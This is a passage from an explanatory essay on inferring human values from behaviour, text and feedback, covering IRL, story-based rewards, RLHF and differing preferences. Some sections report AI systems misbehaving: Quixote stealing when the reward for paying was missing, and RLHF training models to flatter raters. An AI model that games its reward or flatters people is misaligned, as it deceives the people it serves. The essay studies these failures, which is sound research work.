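Russell meant selfishness to fail too, but whether it does depends on the circumstances. Selfish herders who share a pasture may ruin it and all end up poor, while selfish traders with enforceable contracts may do well. The same reward function would fail in one place and pass in the other. Real people may also be partly selfish and partly Kantian. Alger and Weibull (2012) found in *Homo Moralis* that a mixture of the two is evolutionarily stable when people can't see each other's preferences, so a filter would have to draw a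 line on a continuous scale.

Envy exposes a technical problem with the test. Suppose Alice's reward is her own well-being minus the amount by which Bob's exceeds it. This equals twice her well-being minus his. It ranks outcomes in the same order as the envious row in the table, which is her well-being minus half of his. If both people have a well-being of 10, the first formula gives each of them 10 and the second gives 5. No one can tell the two formulas apart by watching Alice, because they differ only in scale. "Not much reward" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Russell had hoped to avoid constraints that depend on one culture's morals, but someone would have to set the pass mark and decide who counts as "everyone".

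Harsanyi's filter doesn't need a threshold for how good a person must be. It leaves selfishness alone, because when C is zero there is nothing to remove. The machine protects Bob from a selfish Alice by counting his well-being too. But if Bob cares about Alice and she doesn't care about him, her well-being gets the larger weight, so he may end up with less because he is nicer. Russell accepts this in the simple model, and points out that it seems less strange if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

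Harsanyi would exclude envy along with malice, but Russell is more hesitant. One reason is that envy can make people look less caring than they are. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.8 for Bob but loses 0.2 points of reward for every point by which his well-being exceeds hers. Her reward is 1.2 times her own well-being plus 0.6 times his, so she behaves exactly like someone with a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy. Removing the envy would give Bob's well-being a weight of 1.8 under the first description and 1.5 under the second, and nobody can tell from her choices which description is true.

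Envy and pride are also very common. People want many things, such as medals, expensive cars and places at famous universities, partly because others lack them. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. A machine that ignored all such preferences would discard much of what people want, and Russell suspects that some of them may be essential to self-esteem.

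Experiments can separate spite from selfishness. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games in which people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves, which a purely selfish player would never do. In the model, someone who gives up $1 to destroy $5 of another player's money has a C of −0.2 or lower. But people also pay to punish those who break a social norm, and a record of payments and losses may look the same in both cases. To filter out the spite and keep the punishment, a machine needs to know whether the other player deserved the loss.

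Harsanyi's filter therefore needs a list of antisocial motives and a way to recognise them. It also needs the moral principle that nobody has to help with cruelty, which doesn't come from anybody's preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) objects more generally to treating ethics as the maximisation of preferences, and argues that it concerns how to live a flourishing life and what we owe to others. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial motives looks like an example of what we owe to others.

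He also set aside choices that people make rashly or in great excitement, which would include the slap. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, considers this inconsistent and a potential threat to individual freedom. A machine that may overrule any choice it classifies as rash could overrule many choices, such as a decision to climb a dangerous mountain.

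A cruder option is to filter out human feedback that could encourage spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests this, warning that a machine may pick up spite from human preferences. Filtering seems sensible when the data shape the machine's own behaviour, but it would be less useful for a machine that has to protect the roses, because that machine needs to understand what Dan is trying to do.

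### Labelling and ranking the examples

Engineers usually label the behaviour rather than judge the person's motives. Kyriacos Shiarlis and colleagues showed in 2016 that failed demonstrations can make the reward function less ambiguous, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a machine sees Ana make good coffee with hot water in a blue cup. It can't tell whether the water or the cup mattered. If she then makes coffee with cold water in the same cup and labels it a failure, the machine can stop giving weight to the blue cup.

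Rankings carry more information than a split between successes and failures. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues used them to train machines that could outperform their teachers. Methods of this kind look for a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher totals, typically by assuming that

P(B ranks above A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two demonstrations. Suppose three beginners build towers of 2, 4 and 6 blocks, and someone ranks the taller ones higher. A machine that assumed the beginners were doing their best would aim for a tower of about 4. A machine that learned from the ranking can infer that height is good and try for 10, which nobody has shown it. It could also infer something false. If the builder of the tallest tower also worked fastest, the machine may learn to hurry.

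Brown and colleagues gave a condition under which this kind of extrapolation works. But according to Kim and colleagues, Brown's theory guarantees better performance rather than the right set of reward functions. Rankings also help little when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things.

Kim and colleagues use a different kind of label. For each demonstrator k, someone declares an upper limit, ε_k, on how far that person falls short of the best possible total reward. The machine keeps every reward function r that satisfies

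(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ ε_k

for all the demonstrators at once. If a trainee's limit is 0.1, for instance, a reward function under which she collects 0.5 when 0.9 was possible drops out. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set that remains. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators between them expose every seriously wrong candidate.

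They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. To measure the error, they scored the truly best behaviour with the inferred reward function and subtracted that total from the highest total possible under the same function, so zero is perfect.

| Demonstrators | Error, declared limits | Error, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
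| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it fits everyone's behaviour together, and at every portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing. In a second test, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems from up to five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. With the new method, it ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent with maximum entropy, which is worse than chance. These tasks are small and artificial, but they show that the is–ought objection applies even when nobody means harm, because a method that treats common behaviour as good behaviour will learn the mistakes most people make.

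All these methods rely on someone who already knows something about good behaviour. Ana says which cup failed, a judge ranks the towers, and in the portal experiment the researchers set every limit to 0.1. They also had to choose a poor policy for comparison, because many reward functions satisfy the limits, including one that rewards everything equally. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the machine's performance, but someone must still decide what counts as good performance.

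Automatic rankings, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, don't remove this dependence. A program can produce a ranking by adding random mistakes to a demonstration and assuming that the versions with more mistakes are worse. This assumption is reasonable when the demonstrator is a surgeon or a driver. But if the demonstrator is someone who poisons roses competently, the program would rank the most efficient poisoning highest.

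A wrong label can also do lasting damage, because once a declared limit excludes the true reward function, further demonstrations can't restore it. The guarantees for declared limits assume this never happens. Suppose the task is looking after a garden and someone declares that Dan, who now has the right bottle, is at most 0.1 short of ideal. The machine will keep only reward functions under which killing roses is nearly the best thing to do. An accurate limit for Dan would be so loose that it ruled out almost no reward functions.

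## What do written records and human feedback add to observed behaviour?

A camera in the neighbour's garden would record Dan spraying the roses, but not the neighbour's furious letter, Dan's excuse that the pollen makes him ill, the local rule against damaging other people's plants, or his sister's remark that he could have asked for the bushes to be moved. People often write such things down. In his essay for Edge, Russell stressed that the written and filmed record covers our attitudes to people's actions as well as the actions themselves. He compared this to customary international law, which rests only on what states do from a sense of obligation.

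Writing of this kind helps with several of the difficulties in earlier sections. The neighbour's letter describes a harm that is missing from Dan's reward function. If someone walks to a closed café and texts a friend "I thought it was open", the text explains the trip, and a machine doesn't have to guess that they like the walk. A tenancy agreement states that rent is due once a month, a rule that depends on the past and that a machine might never work out from payments. If Carl writes in his diary that he regrets last night's cigarettes, that is a reason to treat them as a lapse. A shopper who complains that she never noticed the cheaper peanuts reveals which options she considered.

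But writing is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. A planner could both light cigarettes and write regretful diary entries whatever Carl's reward function is. To infer Carl's values from the diary, a machine needs a normative assumption, for example that people usually mean what they write in private. This seems easier to accept than most assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and it would apply to many diaries.

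### What people leave out

People mostly write about what they find worth mentioning. Suppose 100,000 people visit a pharmacy and 100 of them steal something. If people write about one in 1,000 ordinary visits and half of the thefts, there will be about 100 accounts of ordinary visits and 50 of thefts. A machine that treated these accounts as a fair sample would conclude that a third of customers steal, when the true figure is one in a thousand. It could correct the estimate by dividing each count by the chance that someone writes about that kind of visit, but the accounts don't include that chance. So the machine needs a model of how authors choose what to write, just as it needs a model of how Ana chooses what to do.

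Fiction probably makes this worse. *The Cognitive Foundations of Fictional Stories* lists more than 70 challenges that people faced during human evolution, the psychological mechanisms that evolved in response, and the story features that trigger those mechanisms. If stories hold our attention by presenting such challenges, they will contain far more danger and conflict than most lives do. A machine that learned about marriage from novels would then overestimate how common affairs are.

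Even when people do write about ordinary things, they may soften what they think. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which people had to comment on a friend's cake. Those who wanted to be both kind and informative might call a terrible cake "not amazing". A machine that took this literally would infer that the cake was fairly good.

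The people who write these records are also an unrepresentative group. Many collections of moral judgements come from online forums or from people paid small sums to write examples. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) warn that forum collections carry the biases of online communities and that non-experts produce much of the data. People who write little, or write in languages that researchers don't collect, contribute almost nothing.

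### Turning stories into rewards

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed training machines with stories, in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016). Their system, Quixote, is meant for people who can't program and may not be able to demonstrate a task physically, but can describe how it usually goes. A companion paper, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl's *Learning from Stories*, sets out the method:

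1. **Clean the stories.** Group sentences with similar meanings into events, so that "she paid" and "she handed over the money" count as the same one. Discard sentences that fit no group, and learn the orders in which events can happen.
2. **Build a tree.** Start at a common root and add each story as a path, branching wherever two stories diverge. Every route through the tree is then an acceptable way to do the task.
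3. **Assign rewards.** Match each event to something the machine can do, and reward the machine when it reaches the next event on its path. Events that occur in more of the stories earn more.
4. **Train by trial and error.** Reinforcement learning fills in the steps that the storytellers left out.

The machine's state includes its position in the tree, which lets it follow rules that depend on the past and stops it from collecting the same reward twice. Without that information, a machine rewarded for entering the bank could go in and out forever, like the vacuum cleaner that kept dumping its dirt.

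Harrison and colleagues tested Quixote on the task of bringing medicine home from a pharmacy in a simulated town. They set the basic reward for a story event at 10 and gave −1 for everything else. The machine learned to see a doctor, withdraw money, buy the medicine and go home. Viewers then watched pairs of recordings and chose the more humanlike behaviour. In 108 comparisons with a machine rewarded only for bringing medicine home, they chose Quixote 74 times and the other machine 20 times. In 91 comparisons with behaviour based on human players, they chose the human version 42 times and Quixote 14 times, and called the rest ties. People kept trying to get a prescription until they had one, while Quixote went to the bank between attempts because that was more efficient.

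The test left out reading, which is the hardest part. The researchers wrote all 213 stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand. To see what would happen if the matching went wrong, they deleted one event at a time. Most deletions did no harm. But when they deleted withdrawing money or buying either kind of medicine, the machine stole instead, because buying took more steps than stealing and no longer earned a reward. The machine also stole when an automatic matching program confused buying the strong medicine with picking it up, unless the reward for paying was large enough to make up for the extra step.

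So Quixote had learned that paying comes next in the story, not that stealing is wrong. It couldn't learn the difference from the stories, because storytellers seldom mention that a customer didn't steal. Harrison and colleagues point out that writers skip steps they consider obvious, and a machine may need exactly those steps to learn to behave honestly.

Quixote treats the stories as setting the limits of acceptable behaviour and assigns rewards that keep the machine within those limits. Unlike IRL, it does not infer why a character in a story wants medicine.

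### Goofus and Gallant

One way to teach a machine that stealing is wrong is to give it labelled stories about bad behaviour. *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, has shown the same two boys in everyday situations since the 1940s. Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly, and *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) explains how this makes the strip a labelled dataset. Researchers label everything Gallant does as positive and everything Goofus does as negative, then replace the boys' names with pronouns so that a program can't infer the labels from the names.

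The 2025 version of the collection has 1,387 short texts from strips published between 1995 and 2017. A language model trained on 832 of them classified 94 per cent of the rest correctly. A program that only judged whether a text sounded positive or negative scored 62 per cent, so recognising good behaviour takes more than detecting a positive tone. However, a similar classifier reached only 73 per cent when Al Nahian and colleagues trained and tested it on the 819 texts with usable pictures, all from 2001 onwards. The drop from 832 to 655 training texts seems too small to explain the gap. Something else about the larger collection may have made the answers easy to guess.

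Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of the classifier in a reward function in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. They built three small text worlds in which a program chooses from a list of actions and receives a description of the result. In the first, a child getting ready for a game can help or annoy teammates. In the second, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by persuasion or, in fewer steps, by violence. In the third, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and misses some possible points by stopping to help people.

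One method multiplied the reward for each action by the classifier's score for how acceptable the action was. Another, called policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the classifier at each step to re-rank the actions the program was considering.

| World | Task reward only | Reward multiplied by the score | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Sticks to the task | About 40% "normative" actions | About 40% "normative" actions |
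| Superhero | Prefers violence | Almost always peaceful | Peaceful more often than not |
| Post office | Doesn't help | Hardly ever helps | Helps much more, but earns about 40% of the best score |

The post office result in the middle column follows from the formula. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any classifier score is still zero, so even a very high score for helping would not have changed what the program learned to do.

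The playground result is weaker than it looks. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if it was not needed for the task and didn't make the program fail, so making fun of a teammate would count. The classifier might not have rated it unacceptable either. Averaged over several descriptions written by crowd workers, making fun of others scored 0.32 for acceptable and 0.20 for unacceptable, while walking south scored 0.28 and 0.37. The wording of the descriptions also affected which actions the superhero chose. The actions were the same in all three sets of descriptions, but the superhero strongly preferred peaceful ones with two sets and mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third.

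People may also disagree with the comic strip's standards of good behaviour, since Gallant is a model child by the norms of Western society when the strip appeared. Some cases can't be labelled simply good or bad. In one strip, a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken the camera, and apologises. Breaking it was bad but owning up was good, and the classifier struggled with examples like this.

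### From taking moral tests to marking them

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested how much language models knew about ordinary morality. They used ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday right and wrong. In one example, Eric sees a man running for the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. The model has to say which character traits Eric shows in each case.

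Workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples, and the researchers removed any that people disagreed about. They took longer stories from an online forum and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. The table gives average scores for some of the models. The harder test leaves out examples that a program could solve from superficial clues.

| Model | Ordinary test | Harder test |
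|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-3, given a few examples | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| BERT-base, trained on the task | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on the task | 71.0% | 47.9% |

For well-being, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to score situations by how pleasant they are. They used pairs of situations that people had ranked, and the same formula that was used in the last section to turn a ranking of towers into a reward function. The scores were sometimes absurd. One model gave "I won $100,000" a score of 15.2 and "I won $101,101" a score of 11.5, which amounts to 98 per cent confidence that the smaller prize is more pleasant. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident.

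These scores are out of date. By 2025, researchers were using a language model to write labels instead of testing whether it could match existing ones. Al Nahian and colleagues first asked people to choose the principle behind each *Goofus and Gallant* picture from a list of 27, such as being responsible. The annotators agreed only moderately, because several principles often fitted the same picture. The researchers then used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to suggest two principles for each example. Human reviewers checked 100 examples and accepted at least one suggestion 93 per cent of the time and both 61 per cent of the time. These figures overstate the model's ability, because it is easier to accept a suggestion than to arrive at the same one independently. Even so, recognising widely shared moral judgements was no longer the obstacle, and much stronger models have appeared since.

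Hendrycks and colleagues had avoided hard cases. When they tested whether the 2020 models could tell controversial stories from clear ones, the best model scored 69 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9 per cent of the everyday moral judgements, so some disagreement remained even among examples chosen as uncontroversial.

### Inferring values from other values

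A machine will meet situations that nobody has faced, however much people do and write. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, de Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so no record of his behaviour reveals this preference. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin must value, such as staying healthy.

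Many AI safety researchers assume that human values are too complicated to predict in this way. De Font-Reaulx replies that people value most things for a reason, and that these reasons connect their values. For example, Miriam might want a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu and thinks the vaccine will help. A machine that knows she doesn't want flu and thinks the vaccine will help can infer that she wants the vaccination, and one that sees her being vaccinated can work backwards to her dislike of flu.

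He gives a formula for the value of an outcome o, which can be simplified to

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. The sum covers every other outcome x that o affects, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine will reduce her risk of flu from 10 per cent to 4. Being vaccinated is then worth −10 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 0.6 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she believed she was immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her. An observer can also use her choice to infer how bad she thinks flu is. If she goes to the clinic although the trip is worth −0.5 to her, flu must be worth −8.3 or less.

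De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL misses these connections, since a machine that watches Miriam might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This criticism is fair for a model whose states leave out flu. If the states include flu, the Q of going to the clinic already reflects what she expects to happen afterwards, just as Ana's Q for brewing reflects the coffee. But observation still can't show whether the reward comes from being vaccinated or from staying well, because potential shaping can move it from the second to the first without changing anything Miriam does. If she says she went because of the flu, a machine can assign the reward to staying well and could offer her some other protection if the vaccine ran out.

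The approach should work best for things that nearly everyone values for similar reasons. A machine shouldn't need to see how people react to an unprecedented catastrophe to infer that they want to avoid one, because it would destroy so much of what they care about. The approach helps less with values that don't depend on other values. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who observed that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. If Dan wants the roses dead because of his hay fever, a machine can look for a better remedy. If he just enjoys his neighbour's distress, he has no underlying reason that the machine could use to find an alternative, and he may claim to have hay fever anyway.

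Reasons can also rest on mistakes. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the truth.

### Why predicting text is not IRL

Language models learn from more human writing than any other kind of program, but they don't infer human values from it in their basic training. A model reads some text and adjusts its probabilities to make the next *token*, a word or part of a word, more likely. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is learning a policy. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it produces no reward function.

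Every policy has some reward function that fits it, so one exists for the text. But as we saw with adversarial IRL, that function may be only the policy in another form. For example, a reward equal to the logarithm of the model's probabilities would favour whatever people usually write next, including insults where people usually write them.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how the two kinds of training are related. For each token a in the human text, their version of IRL minimises

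−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

The first term is ordinary next-token training. The bracketed expression is the reward that the policy implies under maximum causal entropy, where π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so squaring it penalises large rewards. If λ is zero, only ordinary training remains. A larger λ makes the model connect each token with the value of the text that can follow it, which next-token training does not do.

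That connection could matter because models write long passages one token at a time. A small early error leads to text unlike anything in the training examples, which makes further errors more likely. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. IRL matched or slightly outperformed ordinary training, with the clearest gains in mathematics, and produced more varied answers. The gain was clearer in the 2026 experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, described in the first section.

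### Human feedback as Boltzmann choice

Companies usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that this function scores highly. The standard formula for the choices is the one that the last section used for rankings:

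P(A chosen over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two actions and β = 1. If answer A is better by 1, people choose it 73 per cent of the time, which is also how often Ana brews coffee. Learning from comparisons is therefore a form of IRL in which the observed behaviour is a choice between two answers.

Comparisons between finished answers are also much easier to learn from, because the program doesn't need to know how the person discounts the future or what they expect to happen next. Mistakes about those two things were the most damaging in Skalse and Abate's results. The program also knows which options the person considered, because it supplied both. And people can prefer an answer they could never have written, whereas a demonstration only shows what the demonstrator can do.

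Some of the old ambiguity remains. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question changes none of the choices, so comparisons can't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a poor answer to another. The formula also has no place for systematic mistakes. Suppose people choose a flattering comment on their cake over an honest one 90 per cent of the time. As with Carl's cigarettes, they may value the flattery or only be tempted by it. RLHF treats all of its appeal as value and trains the model to flatter. (Raters also differ from one another, and a later section deals with merging their choices.)

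### Recovering a language model's reward function

RLHF trains a language model on a reward function that outsiders usually can't inspect. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover that function by treating the trained model as the demonstrator. They first built a reward function that penalised toxic comments and used it to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the original models. To find a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher, they used a margin method that gave double weight to pairs ranked the wrong way round.

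The recovered functions classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, though the paper's abstract gives a lower figure of "up to 85%". In a simpler test, where the models completed sentences with a single adjective, adding toxic examples made the recovered function more accurate, but adding non-toxic examples made it less accurate. This fits the result with Quixote, which had many stories about paying and none about stealing. A few examples of what to avoid may teach a machine more than many similar examples of good behaviour.

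The accuracy figures don't show that the method recovered the reward function used in training. A faithful copy would have reproduced that function's errors, but both recovered functions agreed with human labels slightly more often than the original did. The researchers had also sorted the text into toxic and non-toxic before the method saw it, so the method could have learned what toxicity is from the sorting alone. Someone auditing a commercial model this way would need to find an objective that they didn't already know to look for.

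### Describing values and acting on them

A program that predicts text well must be able to write both Dan's side of the story and his neighbour's. It may describe both people's values accurately, but that doesn't determine which of them it will help. Russell draws the same distinction in his first principle, since a machine can know what somebody wants without its purpose being to satisfy them.

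The post office clerk example illustrates this in a very small program. A classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant* was available throughout, but a program that used it one way hardly ever helped anyone, while one that used it another way often did. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of such methods, describes GALAD, a later program that plays text-based games. GALAD behaved harmfully 25 per cent less often than earlier value-aligned programs and did 4 per cent better at the games. The review also points out that all such methods depend on how reliable and representative their judges of good behaviour are.

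Larger language models have the same gap. In Ali and colleagues' 2026 tests, models failed to ask for clarification despite instructions to do so.

Murthy and colleagues measured the values behind models' choices instead of asking about them. They gave models the cake problem and similar ones, with the speaker's true opinion as a rating from one to five stars and eight possible comments, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". They assumed that the speaker picks a comment with probability

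P(comment) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression))

where the last term measures how well the comment conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with α in the place of β, and the weights are what the method has to infer.

The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and dated from 2025 or earlier. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. When told to be informative or to make the listener feel good, models shifted their weights in the expected direction, but further than people given the same goals, who kept some weight on both. A model may therefore be able to be honest or kind on request and still not balance the two as a person would.

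Murthy and colleagues also followed eight smaller models through training, using two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two algorithms (RLHF and a related method). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model, and so the text it had learned from, seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or algorithm did. If this holds for larger models, feedback adjusts a balance that the written record, with its exaggerations and omissions, has already largely set.

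These were still multiple-choice questions. Some asked what another person would say, others put the model in the speaker's place, and the main comparison with people averaged over both kinds. A model that picks "not amazing" from a list might still praise the cake in a real conversation with the person who baked it. To find out, researchers would need to observe conversations in which flattery could benefit the model, such as by earning it a higher rating, and then infer from its choices how much weight it gives to honesty.

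## What does the machine learn when people's values differ?

Suppose drivers in a town choose between a fast road and a scenic one. Sixty per cent prefer the fast road, 40 per cent prefer the scenic one, and everyone takes their preferred road on 95 per cent of trips. With β = 1, the true preference for the fast road is ln(95/5), or +2.94, in the first group and −2.94 in the second. The fast road gets 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59 per cent of the trips, so a program that fits one reward function to everybody estimates a preference of ln(59/41), or +0.36.

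That number describes a nearly indifferent driver, and the town has none. It also differs from the average preference, which is 0.59. Yet it reproduces today's traffic exactly, so the mistake shows up only when something changes. Suppose the town introduces a toll on the fast road that costs every driver 1. The pooled estimate predicts that the road's share will fall from 59 to 35 per cent, but it will fall only to 53, because most drivers' preferences are too strong for the toll to change their minds. Differences in preference like these may be one reason why the rewards fitted for Google Maps matched only about half of car trips.

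We could detect the problem if the data recorded who made each trip. If everyone had the pooled reward function, a driver would choose the same road on two trips 52 per cent of the time, but drivers in this town do so 90 per cent of the time. If each driver appears in the data only once, though, a divided town looks exactly like one where everyone is nearly indifferent.

### A reward function for each person or each group

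There is rarely enough data for the obvious remedy, which is to fit a separate reward function to each driver. A driver who strongly prefers the fast road has an 86 per cent chance of taking it on three trips in a row, and the preference that best fits those three trips is infinite. If one of the three trips is scenic, the estimate drops to ln 2, or about 0.69.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, took a middle course and let similar demonstrations share a reward function. Nobody tells their program which demonstrations belong together, so it has to work out the groups and the rewards at the same time:

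1. **Guess.** Choose a number of groups, and give each one a random reward function and a share of the population.
2. **Sort.** For each demonstration, multiply each group's share by the probability that someone with that group's reward function would have acted this way. Scale the results to add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the demonstration belongs to each group.
3. **Refit.** Run IRL once for each group on all the demonstrations, weighting each by its probability of belonging there. Update the shares, and return to step 2.

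Once the program has found the two groups in the town, a single trip reveals a lot about which group a driver belongs to. The probability that a driver is a fast-road lover and takes the fast road is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, while the probability that a driver is a scenic-road lover and takes the fast road is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A driver who takes the fast road is therefore a fast-road lover with a probability of 97 per cent. Finding the groups takes at least three trips per driver, because with fewer trips, different pairs of groups fit the data equally well. The program needs fewer demonstrations when they are longer, because each one contains many choices.

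In one test, 12 paths crossed a small grid with puddles. Five came from a simulated walker who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed for five groups, and the program found the two real groups and three duplicates of them. When either walker might have taken a path, the program split the probability between them.

In another test, a person drove a simulated car in the style of four different drivers, including a safe one and one who hit every other car. The program then had to infer the driver's goal from a new demonstration in one of those styles. It did better when it used the groups than when it learned from the new demonstration alone or treated all the driving as one person's. But the groups were unusually easy to tell apart because one person was acting out four extreme styles.

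The program also needs the number of groups in advance. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 with a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each new demonstration may join an existing group or start its own. Most methods for several reward functions handle only small problems with discrete states, according to the same paper. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mone and Oliehoek describe a program that first groups demonstrations that look alike and only then infers a reward function for each group. It sorted demonstrations and recovered rewards better than an earlier method, without needing to know the number of groups.

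These groups contain demonstrations rather than people, so one person's demonstrations can fall into several groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues mention a driver who wants to reach the shops safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) even lets the reward function change from one step to the next. That suits someone who finishes one task and starts another. But it could also explain Carl's smoking by giving him different values in the morning and the evening, which would count his temptation as one of his values.

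### Learning about one person from others

Sorting people into groups ignores the differences between members of the same group. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) keeps a separate reward function for each person but treats all of them as draws from one unknown population. The program starts with a prior over possible populations and learns about the population and the individuals together. Such a model is called *hierarchical*.

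A simplified version with bell curves shows what this does. Suppose drivers mind hills by 1 on average, with a variance of 1 between drivers, and one trip measures a driver's dislike with an error variance of 4. If Ella's own n trips suggest that she minds hills by 3, the best estimate is

w × 3 + (1 − w) × 1, where w = 1 / (1 + 4/n)

After one trip, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 1.4. The estimate rises to 2 after four trips and 2.8 after 36. At first the program treats Ella much like everyone else, but its estimate depends more on her own choices as the evidence builds up.

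Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their model on simulated demonstrators in random environments, with 50 steps of behaviour from each. As the number of demonstrators grew, the hierarchical model improved because it learned more about the population, while a model that assumed all demonstrators had the same reward function slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical model, since the researchers drew the rewards from the kind of population that model assumes. In the town with two roads, a program that assumed a bell curve would shift its estimates for drivers it knew little about towards the average preference of 0.59, even though no driver has that preference.

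Using other people's choices to infer one person's values can also lead to stereotyping. Suppose a program has learned that 80 per cent of retired drivers prefer the scenic road. It starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a new retired driver does too, even if she actually prefers the fast one. If drivers take their preferred road 95 per cent of the time, one fast trip multiplies the odds that she prefers the fast road by 19, which is enough to correct the error. But if drivers take their preferred road only 60 per cent of the time, each fast trip multiplies the odds by just 1.5, so it takes four in a row to outweigh the initial estimate.

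A program that underestimates how much people vary will take longer to move away from the stereotype. If it assumed a variance of 0.1 between drivers instead of 1, its estimate for Ella after four trips would be 1.2 instead of 2. Ignoring group membership avoids this but makes the program's first guesses about everyone less accurate. How much accuracy to give up is partly a question of fairness, which can't be settled from the data.

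### Different values or different circumstances

All these methods attribute differences in behaviour to differences in reward. But people with the same values also behave differently when they have different incomes, information or options.

Suppose a £5 toll road saves 20 minutes, and Farah and George both value those 20 minutes at 2. Farah is well paid, so £5 is worth only 0.5 to her. George is short of money, so £5 is worth 3.5 to him. With β = 1, Farah takes the toll road 82 per cent of the time and George 18 per cent. A program that assumes £5 is worth 2 to everyone will infer that the 20 minutes are worth 3.5 to Farah and 0.5 to George. A city that planned its roads using these estimates might give the faster ones to richer districts, in the mistaken belief that people like George care less about saving time.

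Including each driver's income in the states would let one reward function fit both Farah and George. Changing the circumstances would also reveal the program's mistake. On a day without tolls, each driver would take the fast road 88 per cent of the time, but the program would predict 97 per cent for Farah and 62 per cent for George.

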